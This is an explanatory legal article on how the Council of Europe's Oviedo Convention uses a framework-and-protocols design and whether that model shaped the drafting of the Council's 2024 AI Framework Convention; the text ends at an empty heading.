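# The Oviedo Convention's framework and protocols as a model for the Council of Europe's AI treaty

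## The Oviedo Convention and how a framework with protocols works

The Oviedo Convention is a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights in biology and medicine. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI treaty), which opened for signature in September 2024, is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The supposed link between them is a design in which states first agree on a treaty of general principles, then write the detailed rules in further treaties that each state can choose whether to join. In 2020, a Council of Europe expert committee studying legal forms for AI rules named Oviedo as one of several examples of a framework convention.

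The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation that has worked on human rights, democracy and the rule of law since 1949. It has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Governments meet in its Committee of Ministers, which adopts treaties. National parliamentarians sit in its Parliamentary Assembly, which can recommend a treaty but cannot adopt one. Its European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The organisation cannot legislate for its members, so a treaty it adopts binds a state only once that state has agreed to it.

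A state agrees to a treaty in two steps, which the Council of Europe's Treaty Office sets out in a glossary. It first signs, which expresses interest in the treaty and an intention to join. A signatory does not yet take on the treaty's detailed obligations, but it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state then ratifies, which gives its definitive consent. A party is a state or organisation that has consented and for which the treaty is in force. Years can separate the two steps. The Netherlands signed the Oviedo Convention on the day it opened, but the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) still showed no Dutch ratification in November 2025. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes a particular provision's effect on itself. A protocol is a further treaty attached to a main one, and in the Oviedo system it binds only the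 states that ratify it. An instrument titled "framework convention" is a treaty like any other, so the same rules apply to it.

### Origins and main rules

By 1990, several countries and international bodies were already writing rules on biomedicine, but each effort covered one region or one topic, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997). This official commentary is not a binding interpretation of the convention, but it records much of the drafting. In June 1990, European justice ministers meeting in Istanbul took up a proposal by the Council's Secretary General, Catherine Lalumière, and asked for a study of a possible framework convention. A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly recommended "a main text with general principles and additional protocols on specific aspects". In September 1991, the Committee of Ministers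 told its bioethics experts to prepare the convention together with protocols on organ transplants and medical research.

A working party began drafting the convention in 1992. A first version went to public consultation in July 1994, the experts settled the final draft in June 1996, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 19 November 1996. The treaty opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least four of them by Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Convention for the protection of human rights and dignity*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the first five ratifiers as Slovakia, San Marino, Greece, Slovenia and Denmark, all member states. Denmark, the fifth, ratified on 10 August 1999, and the treaty entered into force on 1 December, after a three-month waiting period.

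Much of the convention's content was not new. Andorno's *The Oviedo Convention* (2005) points out that earlier human rights treaties already covered physical integrity, privacy and discrimination in general terms. The convention was new in developing those rights for medicine and putting them into one binding multilateral treaty.

The full text is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997). Under Article 2 the interests and welfare of the human being prevail over "the sole interest of society or science", and the drafters meant every other article to be read in that light. Article 5 makes free and informed consent a condition of any medical intervention, and the patient can withdraw it at any time. Separate articles deal with emergencies, serious mental disorder and people who cannot consent. Article 12 confines predictive genetic tests to health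 purposes and health-related research, with counselling. An employer therefore cannot order such a test just to screen applicants, even if the applicant agrees. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of descendants. (Radiotherapy that happens to affect a patient's reproductive cells is not a breach, because that is not its aim.)

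Article 16 sets five conditions for research on people: no comparably effective alternative, risks in proportion to the potential benefits, independent approval of the project, information about legal rights, and express, specific, documented consent. Article 17 sets stricter conditions for research on people who cannot consent. Article 18 prohibits creating human embryos for research. It leaves each state to decide whether to allow research on existing embryos, but a state that allows it must protect the embryo adequately. Articles 19 and 20 govern organs from living donors, and Article 21 prohibits financial gain from the human body and its parts.

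A framework convention is usually understood as a binding treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in carrying them out. Only parts of the Oviedo Convention fit that description. Article 3 requires states to do their best to provide equitable access to health care, but no patient can sue under it. Articles 16 and 17 are as detailed as a statute, and Article 13 and the embryo ban leave little room for discretion. The treaty is a framework mainly because its drafters planned to supplement it with protocols.

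### The machinery in the text

Article 1 requires each party to give effect to the Convention in its own law. A party can let its courts apply the text directly, which suits the articles that state individual rights, or pass legislation, which the more general principles will often need. Parties must also provide court protection against violations, fair compensation for undue damage, and sanctions. A patient cannot bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights under the Oviedo Convention itself, but according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the Court may still consider the same facts if they also violate the European Convention on Human Rights. Outside supervision is otherwise light. Under Article 30, the Secretary General can ask a party to explain how its law implements a provision, and the party must answer.

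Article 27 makes the Convention a minimum standard, so a party may protect people more than the text requires but not less. The drafters foresaw that a scientist might argue that more freedom of research is itself "wider protection" of a right in the treaty. They answered that the phrase refers to protection of the person on whom the scientist experiments.

Under Article 29, the European Court of Human Rights may also give advisory opinions on legal questions about the Convention's interpretation, as long as the opinions do not refer directly to a pending case. A party's government can request an opinion after informing the other parties. The treaty's committee can also request one, by a two-thirds vote in which only representatives of parties take part. Individuals, national courts and states that have not ratified the Convention cannot request one.

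Under Article 31, states may conclude protocols "with a view to developing, in specific fields," the Convention's principles. Any signatory of the Convention may sign a protocol, but it may not ratify one "without previously or simultaneously ratifying" the Convention. A party to the Convention, however, never has to accept a protocol. Under the explanatory report's interpretation, a protocol may not give people less protection than the Convention's principles do.

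Simultaneous ratification is fairly common. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *The Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* records that Switzerland ratified the Convention and the protocol on human cloning on the same day in 2008. Croatia, Iceland, Finland, North Macedonia and Montenegro each did the same with the Convention and the transplantation protocol, according to the dates in the Dutch database. The condition also constrains Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Ukraine, which have signed the transplantation protocol but cannot ratify it until they are ready to ratify the Convention too.

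Article 32 governs amendments and new protocols. A party, the committee or the Committee of Ministers can propose a text. After at least two months, the committee can adopt it by two thirds of the votes cast. The text then goes to the Committee of Ministers for approval, and afterwards out for ratification. Every Council of Europe member can vote in the committee on these texts, even if it has not joined the treaty, so Germany and the United Kingdom can help shape protocols although they have never signed the Convention. An amendment takes effect once five parties, including four member states, have accepted it, and it applies only among the parties that accepted it. The article also required the committee to re-examine the treaty within five years of its entry into force, to keep up with science. Later re-examinations take place at intervals the committee chooses, and none of these reviews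 commits anyone to a change.

Article 36 allows a state to make a reservation only when it signs or ratifies the Convention, and only to the extent that a law already in force conflicts with a particular provision. The state must briefly describe that law. It cannot make a reservation to cover future legislation, or a general one declaring that national law comes first.

Within those limits, states can make reservations to provisions that Article 26 bars them from restricting even for public safety or public health. These provisions include Article 14, on choosing a child's sex, and Article 20, on donors who cannot consent. Armenia has excluded Article 14 because its law lets a family with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next in assisted reproduction. Seven states have entered exceptions to the second paragraph of Article 20, which allows a person who cannot consent to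 give bone marrow to a brother or sister. Six of them let other relatives receive it. The seventh, Türkiye, forbids such donation altogether, and its reservation was arguably unnecessary, since Article 27 already lets a party be stricter.

### One rule, from principle to national law

Organ donation is the easiest example of how the layers work together. Article 19 sets out the general principle. A surgeon may remove an organ or tissue from a living person only for the recipient's therapeutic benefit, and only if there is no suitable organ or tissue from a dead donor and no other comparably effective treatment. The donor must consent expressly and specifically, in writing or before an official body. These limits exist because removal always puts the donor at some risk, if only from the anaesthetic.

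That leaves open questions such as who may give an organ to whom and who advises the donor. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine concerning Transplantation* (2002) settles many of them. Its Article 9 repeats the principle almost word for word. Article 10 adds that an organ donor must have a close personal relationship with the recipient, as national law defines it, or else an independent body must approve the donation. Under Article 11, doctors must assess the physical and psychological risks to the donor and may not operate if the donor's life or health is at serious risk. Article 12 gives the donor a right to advice from a health professional who has no part in the removal or the transplant. Between states that ratify the protocol, these rules count as additional articles of the Convention.

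One addition, Article 15 of the protocol, loosens the earlier text. If the donor gives only cells and the risk and burden are minimal, national law may drop the requirements that the recipient be a sibling and that the donation be potentially life-saving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that protocols may never lower protection, unless cells fall outside what the Convention calls regenerative tissue.

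The last layer is national law. Article 12 of the Swiss transplantation law, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 8 October 2004 on the Transplantation of Organs* (2004), allows removal from a living person on four conditions: the donor is an adult capable of judgement, the donor has given informed and free consent in writing, the donor faces no serious risk to life or health, and no other therapy would bring the recipient comparable benefit. Most of this matches the treaties, but by Switzerland's own account its law lacks their preference for dead donors and their test of a personal relationship or independent approval. Switzerland covered these differences with reservations to the Convention in 2008 and to the protocol in 2009. Overheid.nl's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine concerning Transplantation* lists the latter. Switzerland is still a full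 party to both treaties, so the list of ratifications alone does not show these differences.

### What the method buys, and its price

One reason to adopt a framework first and add protocols later was that the drafters could agree on so little. They had no common definition of "everyone", the holder of the rights in Article 1, so they left the term to domestic law. They also left embryo research largely to domestic law and set aside patents on biotechnology as too complicated. Each omission removed a reason for some government to refuse the whole text. Even so, almost six and a half years passed between the Istanbul meeting and adoption. Negotiating organ waiting lists and the duties of ethics committees at the same time would presumably have taken longer, and there would have been no common minimum in the meantime.

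Protocols also let states respond to events without reopening the main text. Cloning was not on the 1991 list of subjects. After scientists had cloned mammals, a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings opened for signature in January 1998, nine months after the Convention itself, according to the Council of Europe's treaty summaries.

A drawback of this structure is that states must consent to each protocol separately. France signed the transplantation protocol in 2011, on the day it ratified the Convention, but has not ratified the protocol. Greece signed it in 2002, on the day it opened for signature, and has not ratified it either. Both must respect the general principle in Article 19, but neither has a treaty obligation to require a close relationship or an independent body's approval. Protocols can also take a long time. Transplants were on the list in 1991, and the protocol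 entered into force in May 2006. Some protocols may never be adopted. A draft on involuntary psychiatric treatment has been on the work programme since 2011, according to the Council of Europe's *Protection with regard to involuntary measures*, and the Parliamentary Assembly opposed it in 2016.

It is hard to say whether a single detailed treaty would have done better. Each state would have had to ratify only once, and the rules on living donors would have bound every party from the start. But France and Greece might have stayed out, and Switzerland would have needed more reservations.

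## Oviedo's protocols and the gaps in ratification

By November 2025, 31 states had ratified the Oviedo Convention, but only four (Moldova, Montenegro, Portugal and Slovenia) had also ratified all of its protocols. Seven had ratified none of the protocols (Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Denmark, France, San Marino and Serbia), and the other 20 had ratified one to three. These counts are based on the dates in the Council of Europe's chart of ratifications, which uses Treaty Office data.

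### What each protocol adds

The cloning protocol (ETS 168) covers a subject the Convention does not mention. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The Convention lets states restrict many of its rights for reasons such as public safety, but the protocol allows no such exceptions. According to the Council of Europe's treaty summaries, it takes no position on cloning cells and tissue for research or medicine. It also leaves each state to define "human being". When the Netherlands signed in 1998, it declared that it took the term to mean only people who have been born. On that reading, a scientist who cloned an embryo purely for research would not breach the protocol.

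The transplantation protocol (ETS 186) has rules on living donors and also covers organs from people who have died, which the Convention's own articles on transplants do not. It requires states to provide fair access to transplant services, transparent rules for allocating organs, and health and safety standards.

The Convention already makes independent approval a condition of research on people. The research protocol (CETS 195) sets out how an ethics committee should examine a project and adds rules on scientific quality, safety, confidentiality and undue influence on participants. It does not cover research on embryos in the laboratory. Italy signed the protocol in 2005 with a declaration that it would not allow research on people who cannot consent, or on pregnant or breastfeeding women, unless the research had a direct health benefit for the participants.

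The Convention limits predictive genetic tests to health purposes and requires counselling. The genetic testing protocol (CETS 203) adds standards for the quality of genetic services, for information and consent before a test, and for testing people who cannot consent. It also covers screening programmes and contains the first international rules on genetic tests that companies sell directly to the public. But the protocol needed five ratifications, and the fifth, Portugal's, came only in March 2018. By the time it entered into force that July, companies had been selling such tests for about a decade.

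| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Months between | Ratifications within ten years of opening | Ratifications by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention (ETS 164) | 4 April 1997 | 1 December 1999 | 32 | 20 | 31 |
| Cloning (ETS 168) | 12 January 1998 | 1 March 2001 | 38 | 16 | 24 |
| Transplantation (ETS 186) | 24 January 2002 | 1 May 2006 | 51 | 12 | 15 |
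| Biomedical research (CETS 195) | 25 January 2005 | 1 September 2007 | 31 | 9 | 13 |
| Genetic testing (CETS 203) | 27 November 2008 | 1 July 2018 | 115 | 5 | 6 |

The dates and ratifications come from the Council of Europe's chart, and the months are rounded. For genetic testing, the chart lists six states but gives a total of five ratifications. The total seems to omit the Czech Republic, whose May 2019 ratification also appears in an earlier Council of Europe chart.

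Each protocol had gained fewer ratifications by its tenth anniversary than the one before it had by its own, so the decline is not explained by newer treaties having had less time. The protocols' content is a more likely reason. Banning human cloning required little change from governments because no clinic was offering it, while rules on research and genetic testing could mean changes for hospitals, ethics committees and laboratories. The European Union had also legislated on clinical trials in 2001, which may have made the research protocol seem less necessary to its members.

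The genetic testing protocol may change before many states have joined it. The Council of Europe's *Preliminary Draft Agenda/Draft Order of Business* (2026), for the June meeting of its bioethics committee, proposed a working group to re-examine the protocol.

### States outside the Convention

The Convention has 37 signatures. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine have signed but not ratified. Italy's parliament authorised ratification in 2001, but the government has never deposited the instrument needed to complete it. Nine member states have not signed: Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and the United Kingdom. None of the six non-member states on the chart, which include the United States, Canada and Japan, has signed either.

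Some published counts are out of date. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022), for example, gives 29 ratifications, which was correct at the time. Andorra ratified in June 2023 and Armenia in October 2025. Both made reservations, so the number of states with reservations rose from six to eight, according to Overheid.nl's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine*. (Moldova also appears on that list, but it only declared that it would apply the Convention in the territory its government controls.)

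The United Kingdom and Germany are the two most prominent states outside the Convention. Andorno's 2005 article explains that the United Kingdom stayed out because it found the Convention too restrictive, and Germany because it found it too permissive.

Article 18 was an obstacle for the United Kingdom because it prohibits creating embryos for research, which a 1990 British law allows a public regulator to license. The United Kingdom could have ratified with a reservation for the 1990 law, but a reservation covers only laws already in force. In 2001 Parliament widened the purposes for which scientists may use embryos, and a reservation made in 1997 would not have covered the wider rules. Staying out was safer because the United Kingdom expected to keep updating its law on embryo research.

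In Germany the dispute was mostly about Article 17, which allows some research on people who cannot consent, such as young children or people with severe dementia, even if they will not benefit directly. The risk and burden must be minimal, and the results must be capable of helping people of the same age or with the same condition. German critics objected to using vulnerable people to benefit others, and many of them pointed to the medical crimes of the Nazi period. Article 18 was also a problem because it lets states permit research on existing embryos, which German law prohibits. Ratification would not have forced Germany to allow either practice, since the Convention is only a minimum standard, but critics objected to endorsing a European standard they thought too low.

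Article 31 ties every protocol to the Convention, so these disagreements over two articles exclude both countries from the whole system. Germany's 1990 embryo protection law prohibits human cloning, and the United Kingdom made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, yet neither country can join the cloning protocol. Nor can they join the protocol on organ transplants, although neither government's main objection to the Convention concerns transplants. The rule stops states from accepting detailed rules while rejecting the principles behind them, but it also means that each protocol starts with fewer possible parties than the Council of Europe's membership would allow.

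### The dispute over involuntary psychiatric treatment

A fifth protocol has been in preparation for more than a decade. It would regulate involuntary placement in psychiatric facilities and involuntary mental health treatment. Article 7 of the Convention allows treatment of a serious mental disorder without consent only if the person's health is likely to suffer serious harm without it, and only under "protective conditions" that include supervision and a right of appeal. The article leaves the details to national law.

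The proposal came from a review by the Council's bioethics committee of how states had carried out a non-binding recommendation on people with mental disorders, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in 2004. The review found that some states lacked adequate legal safeguards, according to the Council of Europe's page on the draft. The bioethics committee wanted a binding text that would give patients definite rights and serve as a reference for national legislation. The Council's anti-torture committee supported the plan. Drafting began in 2012, and the bioethics committee released a first version for public consultation in 2015.

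The main objection to the protocol is that it would conflict with the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which every Council of Europe member has ratified. Under Article 14 of the CRPD, a state may never treat a disability as grounds for detaining someone. Heuwing (2026), in *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, explains that the UN committee monitoring the CRPD counts mental illness as a disability. In the committee's view, a law that allows detention because of a mental illness breaches Article 14 even if it also requires the person to be dangerous or need treatment. The negotiating history gives this reading some support. States considered prohibiting only detention "solely" or "exclusively" because of disability, but rejected that wording so that disability could not be used as one ground among several.

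Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, expressly allows the lawful detention of "persons of unsound mind", and the Strasbourg court has developed safeguards for such detention. The draft protocol would put many of those safeguards into a treaty. The Parliamentary Assembly first opposed the project in April 2016. In November, the Committee of Ministers replied that the protocol would help prevent abuses. It also expected the text to encourage a gradual move to voluntary care, "in accordance with the spirit of" the CRPD. But it asked the drafters to involve disability organisations directly, and they invited those organisations to attend as observers.

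In December 2019 the bioethics committee asked the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion under Article 29, the first request under that procedure. It asked which "protective conditions" Article 7 requires states to put into law, and whether the same conditions apply when doctors treat someone without consent to protect other people. In September 2021 the Court declined to answer. It accepted that it could give opinions on the Oviedo Convention in general, but held that these questions fell outside its power. The judges reasoned that Article 7 deliberately leaves the details to states, so the Court could not supply them by interpreting the text in the abstract. An answer would also have had to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights and could have prejudged later cases brought by patients.

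The refusal shows a weakness in the Article 29 procedure. The rights in the Oviedo Convention overlap heavily with those in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court may often decline to give advance answers to the questions on which states most need guidance.

The committee went ahead without the opinion and voted on 2 November 2021 to send the draft to the Committee of Ministers, with 28 in favour, one against and seven abstentions, according to *#WithdrawOviedo*, a page by EASPD, an association of disability service providers. In May 2022 the ministers suspended adoption until the end of 2024, as Inclusion Europe's *Joint statement welcoming the suspension of the adoption* reported, and ordered further work, including a recommendation on voluntary care. A joint statement published by Autism-Europe welcomed efforts by Portugal and Bulgaria to go further and have the draft withdrawn.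 Neither country is hostile to the Oviedo system: Portugal has ratified all four protocols and Bulgaria three.

The ministers lifted the pause in early 2025 and asked the Parliamentary Assembly for its opinion. Leyte, a Spanish parliamentarian and doctor, wrote the Assembly's report, *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2025). She accepted that states cannot end involuntary treatment overnight and must regulate it in the meantime, but she opposed the draft because she thought it should have dealt with patients' autonomy first and exceptional measures second. The drafters had replaced "persons with mental disorders" with "persons", but she thought this changed little, because most of the people affected would still have disabilities. She also found it unclear whether the draft, which covers measures "within mental healthcare services", would apply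 to a person having a psychotic episode at home or in the street, where she herself had needed to use involuntary measures.

On 28 January 2026 the Assembly (PACE) unanimously adopted a negative opinion on the draft protocol. The opinion, *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2026), asks the Committee of Ministers to commission a study of whether the draft is compatible with the CRPD before taking it further. It also suggests using a recommendation instead of a protocol, since the long-term aim is to phase out involuntary measures.

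The opinion does not bind the ministers. The European Disability Forum's *Negative opinion on draft Additional Protocol to the Oviedo Convention* reports that the Forum had heard the ministers intended to adopt the protocol anyway. At the start of June they were still examining it. By mid-June they had adopted the separate recommendation on autonomy in mental health care, according to Discapnet's *El CERMI y SALUD MENTAL ESPAÑA celebran la adopción* (2026). The UN committee renewed its call for withdrawal on 1 July, and Mental Health Europe's *Joint Statement* (2026), signed by 13 organisations, followed five days later. In late September Heuwing still considered it premature to call the Assembly's vote a turning point, because the vote had not resolved the conflict between the two bodies of law.

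Both sides have a reasonable case. While hospitals continue to detain and treat people against their will, those people need a right of appeal. Opponents fear that a new treaty on how to use coercion would make it look permanently acceptable and make it harder to abolish. The record of the earlier protocols weakens the case for this one, though. It is meant to help patients in countries with poor safeguards, but it would bind only countries that ratify it, and the last three protocols have 15, 13 and six ratifications. The European Convention on Human Rights, from which the drafters took many of their standards, already binds all 46 member states.

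### Embryos and the human genome

The Council of Europe also planned a protocol on the human embryo and foetus in the 1990s, and in 2003 a working party of its bioethics committee published a report on embryos in the laboratory, but no protocol followed. The Council's treaty summaries list only the four already described, and the bioethics committee's agenda for June 2026 had no item on an embryo protocol, though this does not prove that the committee formally dropped the plan. The committee still considers the subject, and its papers for the same meeting included a survey of national laws on nuclear transfer, the technique behind cloning, and how they relate to Article 18. That article was itself enough to keep the United Kingdom out, so a more detailed treaty on embryos would have been very hard to agree.

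The re-examination of Article 13, which bans deliberately altering descendants' genomes, had a clearer result. New gene-editing tools had made such changes much easier to attempt, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Some scientists and ethicists argued that the 1997 ban was out of date. After a long review, the bioethics committee decided not to propose an amendment, and in 2022 it instead clarified some of the article's terms and how it applies to research. The Genetic Literacy Project's page, which openly criticizes people who play down the ban, describes this conclusion as a finding that the ban is not out of date. The decision kept the existing rule for the Convention's parties but had no legal effect on the nine member states that never signed.

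### Use by the Strasbourg court

The Oviedo Convention has had some influence on countries that have not ratified it, because the European Court of Human Rights sometimes refers to it when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights.

*Glass v. the United Kingdom* (2004) is a good example, since the United Kingdom has never signed the Oviedo Convention. In 1998 doctors at a British hospital gave diamorphine, a strong opioid, to a severely disabled 12-year-old boy against his mother's wishes. The Court found that the hospital had violated his right to private life, mainly because it had not asked a British court to settle the disagreement. The Court also compared the British rules on consent with the standards of the Oviedo Convention and found them consistent. This comparison did not decide the case, because the fault lay in the hospital's conduct, but the Court had still used the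 Convention as a benchmark for a country that had not signed it. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about trade unions, the Court cited *Glass* to support its view that it may consider treaties that the state in question has not ratified.

*Parrillo v. Italy* (2015) concerned a state that had signed the Oviedo Convention but not ratified it. An Italian woman wanted to donate five frozen embryos to research after her partner's death, but Italian law prohibited it. The Court upheld the prohibition. It cited Article 18 of the Convention as one of the few limits that European rules place on embryo research, and concluded that states otherwise have wide discretion. The Convention leaves most aspects of embryo research unregulated, which helped Italy defend its law.

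These references make the Convention more influential than its ratifications alone suggest, but they do not substitute for ratification. The Court can find violations only of the European Convention on Human Rights, so it cannot use Oviedo's Article 18 to order the United Kingdom to stop creating embryos for research, or hold Germany to the detailed duties in a protocol.

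## How Oviedo entered the design of the AI treaty

When the Council of Europe began considering rules for AI in 2019, the Oviedo Convention had been in force for almost 20 years. The clearest evidence of a link between Oviedo and the AI treaty is a committee report from December 2020, which gives Oviedo as one of several examples. A clause in a 2023 draft of the treaty also follows Oviedo's wording closely. Otherwise the documents contain very little about Oviedo, and the treaty's negotiators explain its design in other ways.

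### From CAHAI to the treaty

In May 2019, ministers meeting in Helsinki asked for a study of a possible legal framework for AI, according to *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (2025) by Hernández Ramos, a Spanish law professor who later chaired the committee that negotiated the treaty. On 11 September, the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to carry out the study. CAHAI divided the preparation among three working groups, on policy, public consultation and legal frameworks, according to a Council of Europe document on their work. It adopted the Feasibility Study on 17 December 2020, as the Council of Europe announced in *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

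The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was already asking for a binding instrument, possibly a convention open to non-members, that would take a comprehensive approach and cover the whole life cycle of AI systems. In 1991, by contrast, it had asked for a main text on bioethics with protocols on specific aspects.

CAHAI was more cautious. According to MediaLaws, it asked the ministers to let it work out the elements of a legal framework that "could include" a binding instrument, alongside non-binding texts and separate work on instruments for particular sectors. The ministers made this work a priority in May 2021. CAHAI finished in December with a second paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced CAHAI in January 2022.

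The official commentary on the AI treaty, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), quotes CAI's instructions. The ministers wanted a text "conducive to innovation" that could include a binding instrument with "general common principles" and a "transversal character", meaning that it would apply across all sectors. They had asked for general principles before CAI wrote its first draft in the summer of 2022. The negotiators, who included the European Union and 11 non-member states, reached agreement on 14 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

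### Five possible forms

The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study compared five forms that new rules could take. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights could create new rights that people affected by AI could enforce before the Strasbourg court. But it would bind only the states that ratified it, and technical requirements don't fit well in a short list of rights.

Another possibility was to update existing treaties, such as those on data protection and cybercrime. This would use existing institutions, but each treaty covers only part of the problem. An unfair decision by an algorithm, for instance, may involve no crime.

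A detailed new convention could give people specific rights and companies more legal certainty, but its rules might be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. A framework convention would be easier to adapt, though its protection would be less definite because states would have more discretion in carrying it out. Non-binding texts would be the easiest to adopt and revise, but no one could enforce them.

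A general treaty could be combined with non-binding guidance and rules for particular sectors, and CAHAI proposed roughly that combination to the ministers.

### How the study used Oviedo

Paragraphs 134 to 141 of the study discuss the choice between a convention and a framework convention. A convention regulates a particular matter concretely, usually by creating rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broader principles and areas for action and leaves more to the states.

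The study calls adding later protocols the "framework convention and protocol approach". Its first example of a framework convention is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities. It then counts the Oviedo Convention as one too, although the word "framework" is not in that treaty's title.

Oviedo is the more useful of these two examples on protocols, because the national minorities convention has none. It is less useful as an example of broad principles, because several of its articles are so detailed. CAHAI used Oviedo only to illustrate a type of treaty, not to recommend that the AI treaty copy its articles.

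CAHAI also warned in paragraph 139 that the approach could add complexity, and noted in footnote 183 that states would have to ratify each protocol as well as the main treaty. It acknowledged in paragraph 144 that the Council of Europe cannot make states ratify anything. The slow ratification of Oviedo's protocols shows that these were serious problems.

In the study's introduction, CAHAI also argued that AI needed a legal response, as biomedicine, pharmaceuticals and the car industry had in the past. A Council of Europe draft from November 2020 already contained the same comparison. The comparison supports regulating AI, but has no bearing on whether the rules should take the form of a framework with protocols.

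### Other treaties as models

In paragraph 137, the study cites the Council's conventions on data protection (Convention 108, from 1981) and cybercrime (from 2001) as "successful examples". CAHAI had highlighted the same two treaties a month earlier in a presentation to another committee. Its slides, the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Ad hoc Committee on artificial intelligence* (2020), introduce the organisation's work by listing both treaties with the European Convention on Human Rights. They call Convention 108 the "grandmother of GDPR", referring to the European Union's data protection law.

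Both treaties suited CAHAI's purpose better than Oviedo did in one important respect, since the Council of Europe wanted countries outside Europe to join its AI treaty. The United States, Canada and Japan are all parties to the cybercrime convention, but none of them has signed Oviedo. Hernández Ramos similarly compares the growing number of non-European observers in CAI to the pattern with Convention 108, which the European Union and other states later adopted and developed.

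The data protection and cybercrime conventions also have protocols, and either could have given drafters a precedent for adding to a treaty later. A provision for further instruments in the AI treaty would therefore not by itself be evidence of Oviedo's influence. Oviedo differs from the other two because its drafters planned a series of protocols on specific subjects from the beginning.

The explanatory report identifies several sources for the AI treaty's text. The definition of an AI system comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the exemption for national defence uses language from the Council of Europe's statute. The final clauses, which cover matters such as ratification and amendment, are mostly based on a standard set that the Committee of Ministers adopted in 2017. The report lists the cybercrime convention among the precedents for the clause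 that accommodates federal states.

Oviedo appears only once, in a list of human rights treaties that the negotiating states might already have joined. The list, which also includes treaties on torture, human trafficking and violence against women, is meant to show which existing obligations states must respect when they use AI. It does not present any of these treaties as a model.

### What changed in the preamble

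The preamble of the revised "zero draft", an early text that CAI used for its first reading, comes closest to describing an Oviedo-style system. It states that the treaty's "framework character" means that states may supplement it with "further binding or non-binding instruments" to address the challenges of using AI "in specific sectors". Oviedo's article on protocols similarly provides for developing its principles "in specific fields".

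The resemblance may be a coincidence. CAHAI had already proposed combining a general instrument with sectoral ones, and binding rules with non-binding ones. The draft's wording fits that proposal at least as well as it fits Oviedo. The draft does not use the word "protocol" or name any subjects for future treaties.

CAI then shortened the sentence. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from July, refers only to "further instruments to address specific issues". That draft uses an asterisk to mark proposals by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. This sentence has no asterisk, which means that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on it during the first reading. The Council of Europe (2023) draft published on 18 December keeps this wording.

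The change has little practical effect. "Further instruments" can still include protocols, and no wording in a preamble would prevent states from concluding another treaty. "Issues" is also broader than "sectors" and could cover a problem such as legal liability, which arises in medicine, policing and banking. But the later text no longer states that binding additions are possible.

There is no documented reason for the change. The drafts do not explain it, and the explanatory report does not comment on the sentence. The negotiators may have been retreating from the idea of protocols, perhaps to reassure governments that did not want more obligations, or they may simply have wanted a shorter text.

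### A clause that resembles Oviedo

Article 19 of the July 2023 draft, on public consultation, is better evidence of borrowing. Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention requires parties to ensure that "fundamental questions raised by" developments in biology and medicine are "the subject of appropriate public discussion", considered "in the light, in particular, of relevant" medical, social, economic, ethical and legal implications. The AI draft uses all three quoted phrases but replaces biology and medicine with the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI systems, and medical implications with environmental ones.

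Someone preparing the draft most likely adapted the Oviedo clause, since so much shared wording is unlikely to be an accident. The data protection and cybercrime conventions are unlikely sources because they have no comparable duty to hold a public debate. The asterisk on the article means that it came from CAI's chair, with help from the Council of Europe's Secretariat, and that the committee had not yet discussed it.

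The negotiators then moved away from the original wording. By December, "fundamental" questions had become "important" ones, and states had to arrange public discussion only "as appropriate". The Secretariat also offered an alternative under which such questions would be "duly considered through" discussion and consultation. The explanatory report suggests ways to carry out the final article, including surveys, citizen juries and public hearings, but does not mention Oviedo as a source. The lack of a mention elsewhere in the report therefore does not rule out Oviedo's influence on other articles.

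Article 22 of the July draft also looks borrowed from Oviedo, but the evidence is weaker. It allows states to give people "a wider measure of protection" than the treaty requires, in almost the same words as Oviedo's Article 27. But Convention 108 used nearly identical language in 1981, so the AI treaty's drafters could have taken it from there or from general Council of Europe practice.

Even if both clauses came from Oviedo, they would show only that the drafters reused some of its text. Neither clause concerns protocols, and the drafters could have copied a sentence about public debate without having any view on how states should add to the treaty later.

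### How the negotiators explain the design

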